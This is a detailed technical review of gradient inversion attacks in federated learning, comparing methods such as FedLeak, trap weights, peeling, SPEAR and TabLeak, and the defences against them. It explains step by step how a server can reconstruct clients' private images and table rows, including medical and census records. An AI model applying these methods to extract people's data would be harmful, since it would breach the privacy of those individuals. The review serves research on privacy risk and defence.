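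Fan and colleagues suspected that reconstructions were noisy because the searches failed to match the client's gradient, rather than because many images share that gradient, which would prevent any search from picking out the right one. On a small network, an early attack stopped when its reconstruction's gradient was still 0.15 to 0.2 away from the client's. Adding random noise of 16 brightness levels out of 255 to the true image moved its gradient by less than 0.1, so even this noisy copy matched the client's gradient more closely than the attack's result did. Restarting the attack from other random images did not help.

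FedLeak changes the search in two ways. First, it matches only the half of the gradient entries that are largest in the guess's own gradient. On batches of 32 CIFAR-10 images, this scored 21.3 dB, compared with 15.1 dB for matching every entry. Second, before each move it computes the slope where that move would land and mixes it with the current slope. For example, suppose a search minimises x² from x = 0.5 with a step size of 1. The slope is 1, so the search moves to −0.5, where the slope is −1, and it keeps alternating between the two points. Mixing 70% of the first slope with 30% of the second gives 0.4, so the search moves to 0.1 instead. The effect of this second change is hard to judge because the table of scores for different mixing weights repeats five numbers from the table on how many entries to match.

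Fan and colleagues chose realistic settings by reviewing published applications, mostly medical, and the examples that come with federated-learning software. Typical batches had 16 to 64 images, and clients usually took either one local step or one pass through their data. With one step and batches of 16, FedLeak scored 23.1 dB on CIFAR-10, while three older attacks scored at most 11.3 dB. On batches of 64 ImageNet photographs, FedLeak scored 19.0 dB.

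The tissue images were the hardest dataset. Each client had 200 of them, so one pass in batches of 16 took about 12 steps. The scores below are PSNRs in decibels.

| Images used for the update | One step on one large batch | Several steps on batches of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18.40 | 18.40 |
| 32 | 17.73 | 16.74 |
| 64 | 16.06 | 15.57 |
| 192 | not tested | 13.55 |

Four steps lowered the quality of FedLeak's reconstructions by 2.8 dB, and a single step on the same number of images lowered it by 2.3 dB. Most of the loss therefore came from having more images to separate rather than from the extra steps. Three volunteers judged that 20.4% of FedLeak's reconstructions after 12 steps overlapped strongly with the originals, compared with 0.35% for ROG, an older attack that relies on data resembling the clients'.

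### How far the verdicts conflict

The two teams agree about the older attacks. In the tests by Fan and colleagues, the attack of Geiping and colleagues had a PSNR of 8.6 dB after 12 steps, no better than random noise usually scores. FedLeak would also fail at 12 steps by the standard of Du and colleagues, because its LPIPS was more than three times their limit. But Fan and colleagues consider an image safe only when its PSNR is below 10 dB. Many reconstructions score above 10 dB but fail the standard of Du and colleagues, so Fan and colleagues would count them as leaks and Du and colleagues would count them as safe.

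Neither limit is a natural boundary. Huang and colleagues judged that their attack, with no defence in place, recovered single CIFAR-10 images well, although its average LPIPS was 0.19. LPIPS values also depend on the image size and on which network extracts the features. Du and colleagues, however, showed reconstructed clocks with the right outline but the wrong time. A volunteer might similarly recognise a type of tissue in a picture that lacks the details a pathologist would need.

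The two studies mostly describe different conditions, so both sets of measurements can be right. A client that sends single gradients, or that has a couple of hundred images, can leak recognisable pictures to a passive server that uses a good search method. Neither team showed this for clients that take hundreds of steps per round, such as the 300 in the experiment by McMahan and colleagues. The 400-step clients of Zhu, Huang and Xie withstood only the older attacks.

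### Batches, local steps, training and depth

Du and colleagues measured the effect of batch size on CIFAR-10, counting an image as recovered only if its PSNR was above 18 dB and its LPIPS was below 0.1. The search over pixels recovered 67% of images from batches of five, 35% from batches of ten, 4% from batches of 20 and none from batches of 50. At batch size 20, the average LPIPS was 0.093, which met the LPIPS threshold even though few images were recovered, so an average can hide how few images leak. With the generator, the most exposed image still had about a 9% chance of being recovered over ten attempts, even in batches of 100.

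The two-parameter model shows how much extra local steps can distort the server's reconstruction. The private example is again (2, 3), and its first gradient is (4, 6). At a learning rate of 0.01, the second step's gradient is (3.48, 5.22). A server that treats the average of the two as a single gradient would infer (1.93, 2.90), which is nearly right. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first step overshoots, the second gradient is (−1.2, −1.8), and the server would infer (1.18, 1.77). Fan and colleagues' clients used a learning rate of 0.0001, while Zhu, Huang and Xie used rates up to 0.1. This difference probably helps explain why FedLeak lost so little from the extra steps.

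A server can partly compensate by replaying the client's training on its guessed images. Guo and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 using Geiping and colleagues' attack. For clients that made five passes over their data in batches of 16, the attack scored 14.9 dB when the server knew every training setting and 11.0 dB when it treated the update as one gradient. With batches of one image, the attack scored only 11.5 dB even when the server knew every setting. A larger batch can therefore help the attacker under FedAvg, because a client with a fixed amount of data takes fewer steps to get through it.

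Training the model also weakens the older attacks. When Du and colleagues attacked nine image networks over 100 rounds, the scores were highest near the start, and the PSNR for VGG-11 fell below 10 dB after about 15 rounds. They found that in a trained network a slight change to the image can change the gradient abruptly, which makes the slope a poor guide for the search. Guo and colleagues add that different images produce more similar gradients in a trained network. Fan and colleagues saw a milder effect with FedLeak, which scored 19.6 dB on batches of 32 tissue images with random weights and 17.7 dB with pretrained ones. Its results hardly changed after several rounds. The claim by Du and colleagues that reconstruction works only early in training therefore holds for the attacks they tested, but not for every passive attack.

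Studies have found opposite effects of network depth on reconstruction. Guo and colleagues found that a single image was harder to reconstruct through a 50-layer ResNet than a batch of 64 was through an 18-layer one. But when Fan and colleagues increased the depth from 10 layers to 34, FedLeak's reconstructions improved by 1.2 dB on batches of 32 and 1.9 dB on batches of 64. A deeper network supplies more gradient entries, and so more equations about the image, but it also makes the search more likely to get stuck. FedLeak seems to search well enough to benefit from the extra equations.

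A result from Du and colleagues supports this reading. In GoogLeNet, matching only the gradient of one early block, which has 2.3% of the parameters, gave an LPIPS of 0.088, while matching the full gradient gave 0.205. They also found that a ResNet's skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it, help the attacker, and that cutting any one of them made the attack much less effective. Guo and colleagues recommend more complicated networks as a defence, but that advice is risky given FedLeak's results.

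### Generators and altered models

Guo and colleagues also compared direct search with attacks that use a generator and attacks in which an active server alters the model. They consider direct search the most practical because it needs nothing beyond the protocol, but they found its results unsatisfactory.

Each generator attack depended on an extra condition. One, which adjusts the generator's weights, worked only when the clients' model used sigmoid activations. The inputs mostly lay between −2 and 2, where the sigmoid is almost a straight line and therefore easy to invert. The attack of Wu and colleagues, which needs data similar to the clients', worked about as well on trained networks as on untrained ones. Zhu, Huang and Xie also questioned an attack with a pretrained generator because its pictures became clearer when clients had more data and trained for longer. An attack that actually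 recovered images from the gradient should have got worse. When they replaced the generator with an untrained one, the attack recovered nothing.

Active servers were far better at reconstructing images. In an attack called Robbing the Fed, the server inserts an extra layer at the front of the model. With 1,000 neurons in that layer and batches of 64, Guo and colleagues recovered 60 of 64 images from CIFAR-10 and 61 of 64 from ImageNet. Batch size and training stage had little effect. In tests by Zhu, Huang and Xie, the attack still worked with five local passes, but a ResNet with the extra layer failed to learn its task. A server operator who also wants a working model would have to avoid that damage.

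### What noise, pruning and clipping cost

Huang and colleagues tested pruning as a defence with clients that trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the labels and the exact batch statistics. A higher LPIPS score means better protection.

| Entries pruned | Model accuracy | LPIPS, one image | LPIPS, batch of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 0.19 | 0.45 |
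| 70% | 93.0% | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| 90% | 90.6% | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| 99% | 88.6% | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 99.9% | 83.6% | 0.52 | 0.61 |

The images were still recognisable after 90% of the gradient entries were pruned. Huang and colleagues concluded that pruning alone might have to remove 99.9%, lowering accuracy by about ten percentage points. They got a better trade-off by pruning 90% and having each client blend every training image with three others and flip the signs of random pixels. For batches of 32, this combination raised the LPIPS to 0.73, compared with 0.63 for pruning 99.9%, and accuracy was 86.1%.

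Clipping offers much less protection. Du and colleagues found that even a limit tight enough to reduce accuracy a lot had almost no effect on the attacks. Clipping that shortens the whole gradient leaves its direction unchanged, so it doesn't hinder a search that compares only directions. Du and colleagues had more success with quantisation, which rounds the gradient's entries to a few possible values. Two-bit quantisation stopped the direct and generator searches on CIFAR-100 and lowered the accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet by no more than 5%. The attacked client held only ten images and took a single step, which made the attacker's task easier. The team also claims more generally that simple defences preserve accuracy, but they accepted losses of up to 30%.

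Enough noise works, but the amount that stopped the original attack reduced accuracy by about 31 percentage points. Du and colleagues tested four defences against ROG, an attack designed to withstand altered gradients, and noise gave the best protection on both models and both datasets. LPIPS ranged from 0.16 to 0.23 with noise, but was only about 0.05 with clipping on CIFAR-100. ROG also overcame pruning in one case, with an LPIPS of 0.091 on CIFAR-100 using a transformer model.

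Attackers can partly overcome a defence by preparing for it, as Wu and colleagues did by training their attack on noisy gradients. FedLeak had no such training, but stopping it still greatly reduced the model's accuracy. When clients took one local step on the tissue images, the undefended model reached about 90% accuracy. Of the defences Fan and colleagues tried, only quantisation pushed FedLeak below 10 dB, and it cut accuracy to 10%. They tested four-bit and one-bit quantisation, but not the two-bit version that had worked for Du and colleagues. With 12 local steps, the undefended model reached about 85% accuracy, and clients could hold FedLeak to the 10 dB limit while keeping accuracy at about 50%.

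Fan and colleagues also tested differentially private noise combined with a defence that prunes part of the update. FedLeak still recovered some content at ε = 1,000 but failed completely at ε = 100. An ε of 100 gives almost no formal privacy guarantee, so a better attack might still succeed.

Secure aggregation hid the images without reducing accuracy. With 12 local steps, FedLeak did much worse when the server saw only the sum of two clients' updates, and it failed when the sum covered three clients and 576 images. The cryptography took 702 seconds per client in each round, compared with 2.6 seconds for training.

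## Exact recovery of records from a network's first layer

When a network begins with a fully connected layer, the server can often calculate some of the training examples exactly instead of searching for them by gradient matching. The calculation assumes nothing about how neighbouring values relate, so it works on a row of sensor readings as well as on a photograph. On its own, it recovers only a fraction of a large batch. In September 2026 Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi showed that the server can recover more, sometimes the whole batch, by subtracting each recovered example and repeating the calculation.

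### Dividing one gradient by another

A neuron in a fully connected layer multiplies each input feature by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. The total, z = w·x + b, then goes through a ReLU, which outputs z if it is positive and zero otherwise. An example *activates* the neuron if its z is positive.

Let c be the rate at which the loss rises with z. Raising the bias slightly raises z by the same amount, so the bias gradient is c. Raising the weight on one feature raises z by that feature's value times as much, so the weight gradient is c times the whole input. Dividing one by the other gives the input:

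(∂ℓ/∂w) / (∂ℓ/∂b) = c·x / c = x

The server doesn't need to know c, because it cancels. If z is negative, both gradients are zero and the server learns nothing from the neuron. *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) traces this identity to Phong and colleagues (2017).

In a batch, each neuron's gradients sum the contributions of the examples that activate it. If only one example does, known as an isolated sample, the ratio still equals that example exactly, however large the batch is. If several examples activate the neuron, the ratio is a mixture of them. Bouros and Liavas point out that the mixture's coefficients always sum to one, but some can be negative, so the result may lie far from every real example.

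Some records are isolated by chance. *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2021) tested a passive server on networks with random weights and 1,000 neurons in the first layer. From the gradients of batches of 100 images, the server could directly extract about 22% of the ImageNet images, 26% of the CIFAR-10 images and 6% of the MNIST digits.

### Peeling

Suppose a batch holds three records with two features each: A = (2, 8), B = (5, 3) and C = (4, 6). Three of the network's neurons return these gradients:

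| Neuron | Records that activate it | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (4, 16) | 2 | (2, 8) |
| 2 | A and B | (17, 17) | 4 | (4.25, 4.25) |
| 3 | A, B and C | (12, 4) | 2 | (6, 2) |

The ratio at neuron 1 is A, while the other two ratios match no record. The server has a copy of the model, so it can run A through it and compute A's contribution to the gradients at every other neuron. Suppose A's value of c is 1 at neuron 2 and −1 at neuron 3. Subtracting A's contribution at neuron 2 leaves a weight gradient of (17, 17) − (2, 8) = (15, 9) and a bias gradient of 4 − 1 = 3. Only B's contribution remains there, so B is (15, 9)/3 = (5, 3).

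The server now runs B through the model and finds that its c at neuron 3 is 2. Removing both A and B from neuron 3 leaves (12, 4) + (2, 8) − (10, 6) = (4, 6) and 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, so C is (4, 6).

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi call this peeling, after the decoder for Luby transform codes. These codes protect a message against data loss by sending many combinations of its pieces. When a receiver gets a combination with only one piece in it, it can remove that piece from the other combinations, which may leave another piece on its own. Some attacks on language models also subtract what they have already recovered.

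To compute A's contribution, the server needs A's label as well as its features. With the cross-entropy loss, an example's value of c at a neuron is

c = (1/n) · (Σₖ pₖvₖ − v_y)

where n is the batch size, pₖ is the probability the model assigns to class k, vₖ is how fast that class's score rises with z, and y is the true class. The server can compute everything here except y, so it tries every class. Suppose the model gives A probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 for three classes, and the values of v at neuron 1 are −4, 4 and 12. The sum is then 2, and the three possible labels predict bias gradients of 2, −0.67 and −3.33. The observed value was 2, so A belongs to the first class. This works even when other examples in the batch have the same label, and every label was correct on all eight datasets that Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested.

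The server can use the same comparison to distinguish real records from mixtures. If it runs neuron 2's original ratio, (4.25, 4.25), through the model as if it were a record, no label should produce the observed bias gradient of 4, which came from two records. The server needs this check because subtracting a false record would corrupt every later step. The check also lets an attacker verify a table row, which nobody can do by eye.

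Often several neurons isolate the same example, and the server compares the prediction with the bias gradients of all of them. With only one such neuron and many classes, a mixture could match by coincidence, though this is extremely unlikely when the values must agree almost exactly. The experiments used 64-bit arithmetic, which is more precise than the arithmetic used in most training. Lower precision would force the server to accept looser matches, and errors in recovered examples would carry over into each subtraction.

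### Planted weights and added layers

An active server can choose the first layer's parameters so that more neurons isolate an example. Boenisch and colleagues do this with "trap weights". In each neuron, a random half of the weights are negative, and the other half are positive but slightly smaller in magnitude. For inputs between 0 and 1, the weighted sum then tends to be negative, so few examples activate the neuron.

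Recovery depends heavily on how much smaller the positive weights are than the negative ones. On ImageNet, with 1,000 neurons and batches of 100, making the positive weights 99% as large as the negative ones recovered 45.7% of the images. At 97%, almost no neuron responded to anything, and recovery was 1.3%. At 99.5%, nearly every neuron responded, usually to several images, and recovery was 5.5%. The best setting was 95% for CIFAR-10 and 70% for MNIST, and each recovered 54% of the images. The attacker can find a good setting with a small batch of similar data. Settings tuned on CIFAR-10 worked equally well on CIFAR-100. On photographs of house numbers, they recovered only 26% of the images, compared with 40% for the best setting and 22% for ordinary random weights.

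Fowl and colleagues instead insert a layer in which every neuron has the same weights and measures the same quantity, such as an image's brightness. The neurons have different biases, so each has its own brightness threshold. Suppose one neuron responds to images brighter than 0.40 and the next to images brighter than 0.45. If exactly one image falls between the two thresholds, subtracting the second neuron's gradients from the first's leaves only that image's contribution, and the ratio then gives the image. The subtraction works only if each brighter image has the same c at both neurons, which the server can ensure by giving the neurons identical outgoing weights.

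The server spaces the thresholds so that an image is equally likely to fall into any of the intervals. With 1,000 intervals and 64 images, the chance that an image is alone in its interval is (999/1000)⁶³, or 94%. The attack should therefore recover about 60 images, which agrees with the 60 and 61 that Guo and colleagues measured. Larger batches need more neurons, unless the attacker wants only one image. Fowl and colleagues recovered one photograph exactly from the average gradient of 16,384 photographs by making one interval very narrow. They estimate that this kind of attack can succeed on about one in four batches, whatever the batch size.

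Researchers disagree about how easy these changes are to detect. Boenisch and colleagues argue that a layer of identical weights is easy to spot, whereas their own weights for ImageNet look almost like an ordinary random initialization. Fowl and colleagues reply that the server can shuffle the neurons and mix in random ones, or leave the layer unchanged until the round when it attacks.

*ARES* avoids adding a layer by using a fully connected layer that the network already has, often near its end. The ratio there gives that layer's input, which is the activations that earlier layers computed from the image. The server gives the first convolutional layer random weights and makes the later ones pass their inputs on unchanged. It then searches for an image that is consistent with the activations and has as few frequency components as possible. This is a reasonable criterion because photographs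 can be represented well with few such components. The result is approximate, but its PSNR was up to seven times that of earlier attacks.

Planted weights can also work in a later layer if the server makes every convolutional layer pass the image through unchanged. *ARES* notes that this fails for images normalised to have negative values, because each ReLU sets those values to zero. Its own method, tested on images, text and audio, requires data with a compact representation. A row of a table may not have one, because it has no obvious equivalent of frequency components.

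### The geometric limit on isolation

A neuron responds to all the examples on one side of a flat boundary, which is a straight line if there are two features. It can therefore isolate an example only if a flat boundary can separate that example from all the others. The examples that can be separated this way are the vertices of the convex hull. For points on a page, these are the corners of a rubber band stretched around the points. If age is the only feature, a neuron can isolate only the youngest or the oldest patient.

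In *Cutting Through Privacy*, Diana, Nusser and colleagues (2025) calculated how many of n random points with d features are likely to be vertices of their convex hull. The expected number grows no faster than n^((d−1)/(d+1)) if the points fill a ball evenly, (log n)^(d−1) if they fill a cube, and (log n)^((d−1)/2) if they follow a normal distribution. With two features, the rate for the ball is the cube root of n, so eight times as many records yield about twice as many that a neuron could isolate.

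This limit is severe for tables with few columns but matters much less for images. If a batch has no more examples than features, and no example is a weighted combination of the others, every example is a vertex. An ImageNet photograph at 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a well-placed neuron could isolate any photograph in a batch of 100. Planted weights recovered fewer than half because the neurons were not well placed.

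Diana and colleagues get around the limit by attacking over several rounds. The server gives every neuron the same weights but different biases, which moves the boundary across the data. If the gradient ratio changes between two boundary positions, at least one record lies between them, and the server searches that strip more finely in the next round. Once the server has recovered a record, it subtracts that record's contribution to find the next. To keep each record's c constant, the server also gives the second layer large biases that make the model's class probabilities nearly equal.

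They tested this on ImageNet and on HARUS, a table of 561 features computed from the motion sensors of smartphones worn at the waist. With 1,000 neurons, the attack recovered whole ImageNet batches in ten rounds. For a batch of 4,096 HARUS records, it recovered 71% after ten rounds and 99.98% after 50, compared with 2.2% for planted weights after 50. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) later added a certificate that a strip contains exactly one row. Both attacks need the same client to return gradients on the same data over repeated rounds, which a hospital might do but a phone that joins once would not.

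Peeling can exceed the geometric limit in a single round, because removing the outermost examples turns some of those behind them into vertices. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi present this as its main advantage, but their tests provide little evidence for it. The only table they tested was HARUS, whose 561 features outnumber the 512 records in the largest batch they recovered in full. They did not test a table with ten or twenty columns, where the limit is tightest.

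### Recovery without isolated samples

A passive server can also recover a small batch when no neuron isolates a single example. *SPEAR* (2024) starts from the layer's whole weight gradient, a grid with one row per neuron and one column per feature. Each example contributes a grid of the same size, formed by multiplying each of its c values, one per neuron, by each of its features. The gradient is the sum of these n grids, and its rank normally equals the batch size, n. Standard algebra can split the gradient into n pieces, but in infinitely many ways, most of which mix the examples together.

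The ReLU makes it possible to find the correct split. In an untrained network, each example fails to activate about half of the neurons, so about half of its c values are zero. *SPEAR* picks n − 1 neurons at random and computes the one blend of the pieces that is zero at all of them. If an example activates none of these neurons, the blend is usually that example's own list of c values. The attack detects this by checking the other neurons, since an example's own list is also zero at about half of them and a blend of several examples would not be.

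On ImageNet, with batches of 20, *SPEAR* scored 124 dB, while Geiping and colleagues' search scored 19.6 dB. *SPEAR* also worked on batches of 16 rows from ADULT, a census table, and recovered every categorical value correctly. But each additional example roughly halves the chance that a random pick succeeds, and recovering a batch of 16 takes about 180,000 picks. With 200 neurons and a cap of two billion picks, *SPEAR* recovered 99% of batches of 20 but only 63% of batches of 24.

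*SPEAR++* (2025) replaces the random picks with an optimisation and can return part of a batch when it can't find the rest. According to Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, with 1,000 neurons it reconstructs batches of up to about 65 examples and fails at 150. Both methods require the batch to be smaller than the number of features, so neither works on most tables.

### Results with 1,000 neurons

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested peeling on a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer and random initial weights. The client returned one FedSGD gradient. With a passive server, the average share of each batch recovered was:

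| Dataset | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| ImageNet | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 100% | 72.2% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| HARUS (sensor records) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| EMNIST (handwritten letters) | 67.2% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| MNIST | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

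The ImageNet result is much higher than the 22% that Boenisch and colleagues got from chance isolation with batches of 100 and the same number of neurons. The gain comes from using neurons that several examples activate, which a server that only takes ratios cannot use. The paper's introduction describes recovery of 94–100% at batch sizes up to 128 on image benchmarks in general, but at 128 only ImageNet and CIFAR-100 reached that level.

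Recovery falls steeply because peeling relies on each recovered example to find others. The process stops when no remaining neuron has exactly one unrecovered example, even if most of the batch is still unknown. On MNIST, peeling has few examples to start from, since only about 6% of the digits in a batch of 100 are isolated by chance. *SPEAR++* needs no isolated samples and might do better on such data, but Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi compare the two methods only by batch size, not by dataset.

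An active server can make the chain less likely to break by controlling how many examples activate each neuron. Luby's codes use a nearly optimal mix of combination sizes, called the robust soliton distribution. In its basic form, half of the combinations contain two pieces, a sixth contain three, a twelfth contain four, and so on, while one in n contains a single piece. The robust version adds more single pieces to start the process and more large combinations to sustain it.

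The server imitates this mix by adjusting the biases. To make a neuron respond to three examples, a server that has a batch of similar data computes the neuron's totals for that batch and sets the threshold between the third and fourth largest. Without such data, it estimates the threshold by assuming that the features are nearly independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The results below are for ordinary random weights with only the biases changed.

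| Dataset and batch size | Passive server | Biases set without data | Biases set with similar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 256 | 21.5% | 90.5% | 99.9% |
| HARUS, 300 | 9.1% | 11.0% | 100% |
| ImageNet, 800 | 1.2% | 39.6% | 53.8% |

The version without data also recovered 98% of an ImageNet batch of 300, but it barely helped on HARUS. Many HARUS columns summarise the same few motion signals, so treating them as independent probably put the thresholds in the wrong places. For this table, the attacker needed a sample of similar records.

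Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi also combined peeling with the planted weights of Boenisch and colleagues, which recovered nothing from CIFAR-10. They made the positive weights 99% as large as the negative ones on every dataset, and Boenisch and colleagues had already reported that this setting recovers nothing from CIFAR-10, so the comparison is unfair to planted weights.

### Why unusual examples go first

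If every neuron responded to each example with an independent probability of one half, the chance that a given neuron responded to exactly one example in a batch of 100 would be about 10⁻²⁸, so in practice peeling could not begin. Real neurons vary much more in how many examples they respond to, because the examples in a batch have a lot in common. A neuron whose weights match the average example responds to nearly all of them, while one whose weights oppose the average responds only to an input that differs enough from the rest. These rarely active neurons provide the first isolated examples.

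Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi traced this for a batch of 256 examples on an untrained network with 1,024 neurons. Five rounds of subtraction recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 examples, 61 in total, before the process stalled. Most were unusual members of the batch. In a similar test on ImageNet, the exposed images were visibly darker than the others.

The risk to each person in the batch can therefore be higher or lower than the average recovery rate of 24%. If the same pattern holds for medical records, a patient with extreme readings would be among the first exposed, and might also be the easiest to identify.

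### Conditions the attack needs

Peeling works on a single FedSGD gradient, but its subtraction step fails under FedAvg. To subtract an example, the server needs its c at every intermediate version of the model, and it never receives those versions. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave FedAvg to future work. The ratio of the totals still reveals an example after several local steps if that example is the only one to activate a neuron throughout, because every step then adds a multiple of it. Boenisch and colleagues tested planted weights on clients with five batches of ten CIFAR-10 images and recovered 58% of the images after one local pass and 62% after five.

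Their passive tests also used only random initial weights. Boenisch and colleagues found that the share of a batch isolated by chance rose over 30 passes through the data, from 5% to 17% on MNIST and from 23% to 27% on CIFAR-10. Peeling would therefore still have isolated records to start from in a trained network, but nobody has shown how many more it would recover.

With secure aggregation over ten clients of 60 images each, a passive server would have to separate 600 images at once. Peeling recovered 1.9% of ImageNet images at that batch size. An active server can still recover individual examples from the sum, though Fowl and colleagues note that it can't tell which client they came from. Noise interferes with the division, but some images remained visible in their tests with noise of standard deviation 0.01. Peeling may be more fragile because its certificate relies on nearly exact agreement,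 but Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi report no tests with noise.

Exact recovery requires a fully connected first layer, which excludes most image models because image classifiers usually begin with convolutions. In those models, a passive server can recover at most the inputs to a later layer. *SPEAR* recovered those inputs almost perfectly in the convolutional network VGG16, but turning them back into photographs took an approximate search. Networks for tabular data, by contrast, often begin with a fully connected layer.

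## Recovering rows of a table

Hospitals and banks that use federated learning mostly train on tables. Concern about leaked records has already stopped at least one project, a pilot in which two Swedish healthcare providers predicted which heart-failure patients would be readmitted. According to *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Sweden's privacy authority concluded that the weights the providers shared might contain sensitive information, and that gradient inversion, though difficult, could expose it. Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that a project assesses its privacy risks properly. But most of the evidence for such an assessment comes from images and may not apply to tables.

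An attacker searching for the original data can adjust a pixel gradually, but not a categorical value such as marital status. Most tables also have too few columns for some of the exact methods. Because a wrong row looks as plausible as a right one, the attacker needs a way to tell which recovered rows are correct.

### Turning categories into adjustable numbers

*TabLeak* (Vero, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) presented the first comprehensive reconstruction attack on tables. The attacker is a passive server that estimates the labels, then searches for rows whose gradient points in the same direction as the client's, as Geiping and colleagues did for images.

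To make categories searchable, the attack gives each one an adjustable score, as Zhu and colleagues did for labels. The softmax function then converts the scores in a column into positive fractions that add up to one. If "married", "single" and "divorced" have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the fractions are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The attacker feeds these fractions to the model in place of the usual 1 and two zeros. If a higher first score brings the gradient closer to the client's, the attacker raises it, and the other two fractions shrink. At the end, the attacker picks the category with the largest fraction. Without softmax, the search could drift to values such as 1.4, −0.3 and 0.2, which don't represent any mixture of categories.

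Searches from different random starting points often end at different rows, so the attack runs many searches and pools the results. It first matches their rows, because each search may return the batch in a different order. It uses the search whose gradient came closest to the client's as a reference, and pairs the rows of the other searches with the most similar rows in the reference. It then takes the median of each cell. If five searches give a person's age as 41, 43, 44, 44 and 79, the pooled age is 44, whereas the mean would be about 50.

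Vero and colleagues tested the attack on the ADULT census table, using an untrained network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The scores below are the percentage of cells the attack recovered correctly when the attacker knew the labels.

| Batch size | TabLeak | Without pooling | Without softmax | Geiping and colleagues' search | Random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 91.3 | 91.1 | 53.9 |
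| 32 | 79.3 | 74.3 | 70.8 | 66.6 | 58.0 |
| 128 | 71.4 | 67.4 | 65.2 | 59.5 | 61.2 |

For batches of 8, even the search designed for images recovered most of the table. For batches of 128, it did worse than random guessing, while TabLeak beat guessing by ten percentage points. When the attacker had to estimate the labels, TabLeak's score fell to 86.7% for batches of 8 but stayed at 71.4% for batches of 128.

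### Agreement between searches as a confidence score

The repeated searches also show the attacker which cells to trust. If nearly all of them agree on a cell, the value is probably right. Vero and colleagues measure the disagreement by its entropy:

H = −Σₘ pₘ log₂ pₘ

where pₘ is the share of searches that chose category m. Suppose 27 of 30 searches put "yes" in a yes/no column. The shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.47 bits. An even split gives 1 bit, the maximum for two categories, and complete agreement gives zero. A column with four categories can reach 2 bits, so the attack divides each entropy by the maximum for its column to make them comparable.

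For numbers, the attack assumes normally distributed errors and calculates the entropy from the variance of the results. Doubling the standard deviation adds one bit of entropy. The attacker then ranks the cells by entropy, separately for categories and numbers, without the true data.

For batches of 128, 94.3% of the recovered categorical values were correct in the highest-confidence quarter, compared with 62.8% in the lowest. For numerical values, the figures were 93.5% and 42.2%. Although only 71.4% of all cells were correct, an attacker could still pick out a large set of mostly correct ones, so a modest average accuracy gives little protection. This was the best result on tables in 2023.

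The score is still only a guide, because all the searches fit the same gradient by the same method and can arrive at the same wrong value. About one in sixteen of the most trusted cells was wrong. Diana and colleagues also object that the attacker must repeat the search ten to thirty times.

Vero and colleagues estimated that an attack on cooperating US banks would expose at least 65 million people, a quarter of all adults. But the quarter of the data that the attack recovers with confidence consists of individual cells, which may be scattered across everyone's rows. The attack could therefore reveal a few facts about each of 260 million people rather than complete records for 65 million.

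### How much guessing achieves

The random guesses in the table above come from the actual distribution of each column, which a real attacker would rarely know exactly. Even so, always guessing the most common value is usually more accurate. Suppose 90% of patients have "no" in some column. Random guesses in the same proportions are right for 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of patients, while guessing "no" for everyone is right for 90%. An attack that scored 86% on that column would beat random guessing but do worse than guessing "no" for everyone, which doesn't require a gradient.

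This matters most for the confident cells. If many of them lie in columns where nearly everyone has the same value, guessing that value would also score well. The 61.2% for random guesses covers the whole table, so it isn't a fair comparison for the 94.3% on confident cells. A fairer comparison would be the accuracy of guessing the most common value in each column for those same cells.

Hospital data make the problem worse because they are often sparse (most entries are zero). If a table has 100 diagnosis columns and each patient has five diagnoses, an attacker who fills in zeros everywhere gets 95% of the cells right without finding a single diagnosis. In *Profiling Privacy Preservation Against Gradient Inversion Attacks in Tabular Federated Learning* (May 2026), Osterberg Nilsson, Birr Engvall and colleagues studied MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified hospital records, along with other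 benchmark tables. They found that average accuracy on sparse data can overstate how many complete records an attack recovers, so they compare each result with a baseline and also report the exact match rate, the share of rows in which every cell is right. An attack with a low exact match rate can still do harm, because the attacker may want only a single test result.

### Which columns and updates leak most

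Categories leak more than numbers. On ADULT, TabLeak's accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower for numbers than for categories at the same batch size. Vero and colleagues explain that categories take up most of the encoded row, so a wrong category changes the gradient more than a wrong number does. To recover a category, the attacker also needs only the position of the largest fraction, whereas a number has to be nearly exact. Some of the gap may reflect guessing, since a random guess is right half the time for a balanced yes/no column but rarely for someone's age. Still, many sensitive columns are categorical, such as race or the result of a test for a sexually transmitted infection.

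Osterberg Nilsson and colleagues, who also assume a passive server, found that small batches and updates based on few distinct records were the most vulnerable to leakage. Larger batches and stronger aggregation reduced the leakage but did not eliminate it.

FedAvg gave little protection in the TabLeak tests, partly because its extra training steps added no new records for the attacker to separate. Each client had 32 rows, and the attacker knew the labels. The attack recovered 80.7% of the cells after one step on all 32 rows, and still recovered 73.7% after 40 steps (ten passes over the same rows in four batches). Random guessing got 57.7% right. Geiping and colleagues' search recovered 56.6% in the same setting, so a test with that attack alone would have made the client look safe.

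Training also reduces leakage. TabLeak recovered 79.1% of cells in the first pass of federated training and 64.5% in the fifteenth. A server can avoid this drop by attacking early, unless the client joins after the model has learned the task.

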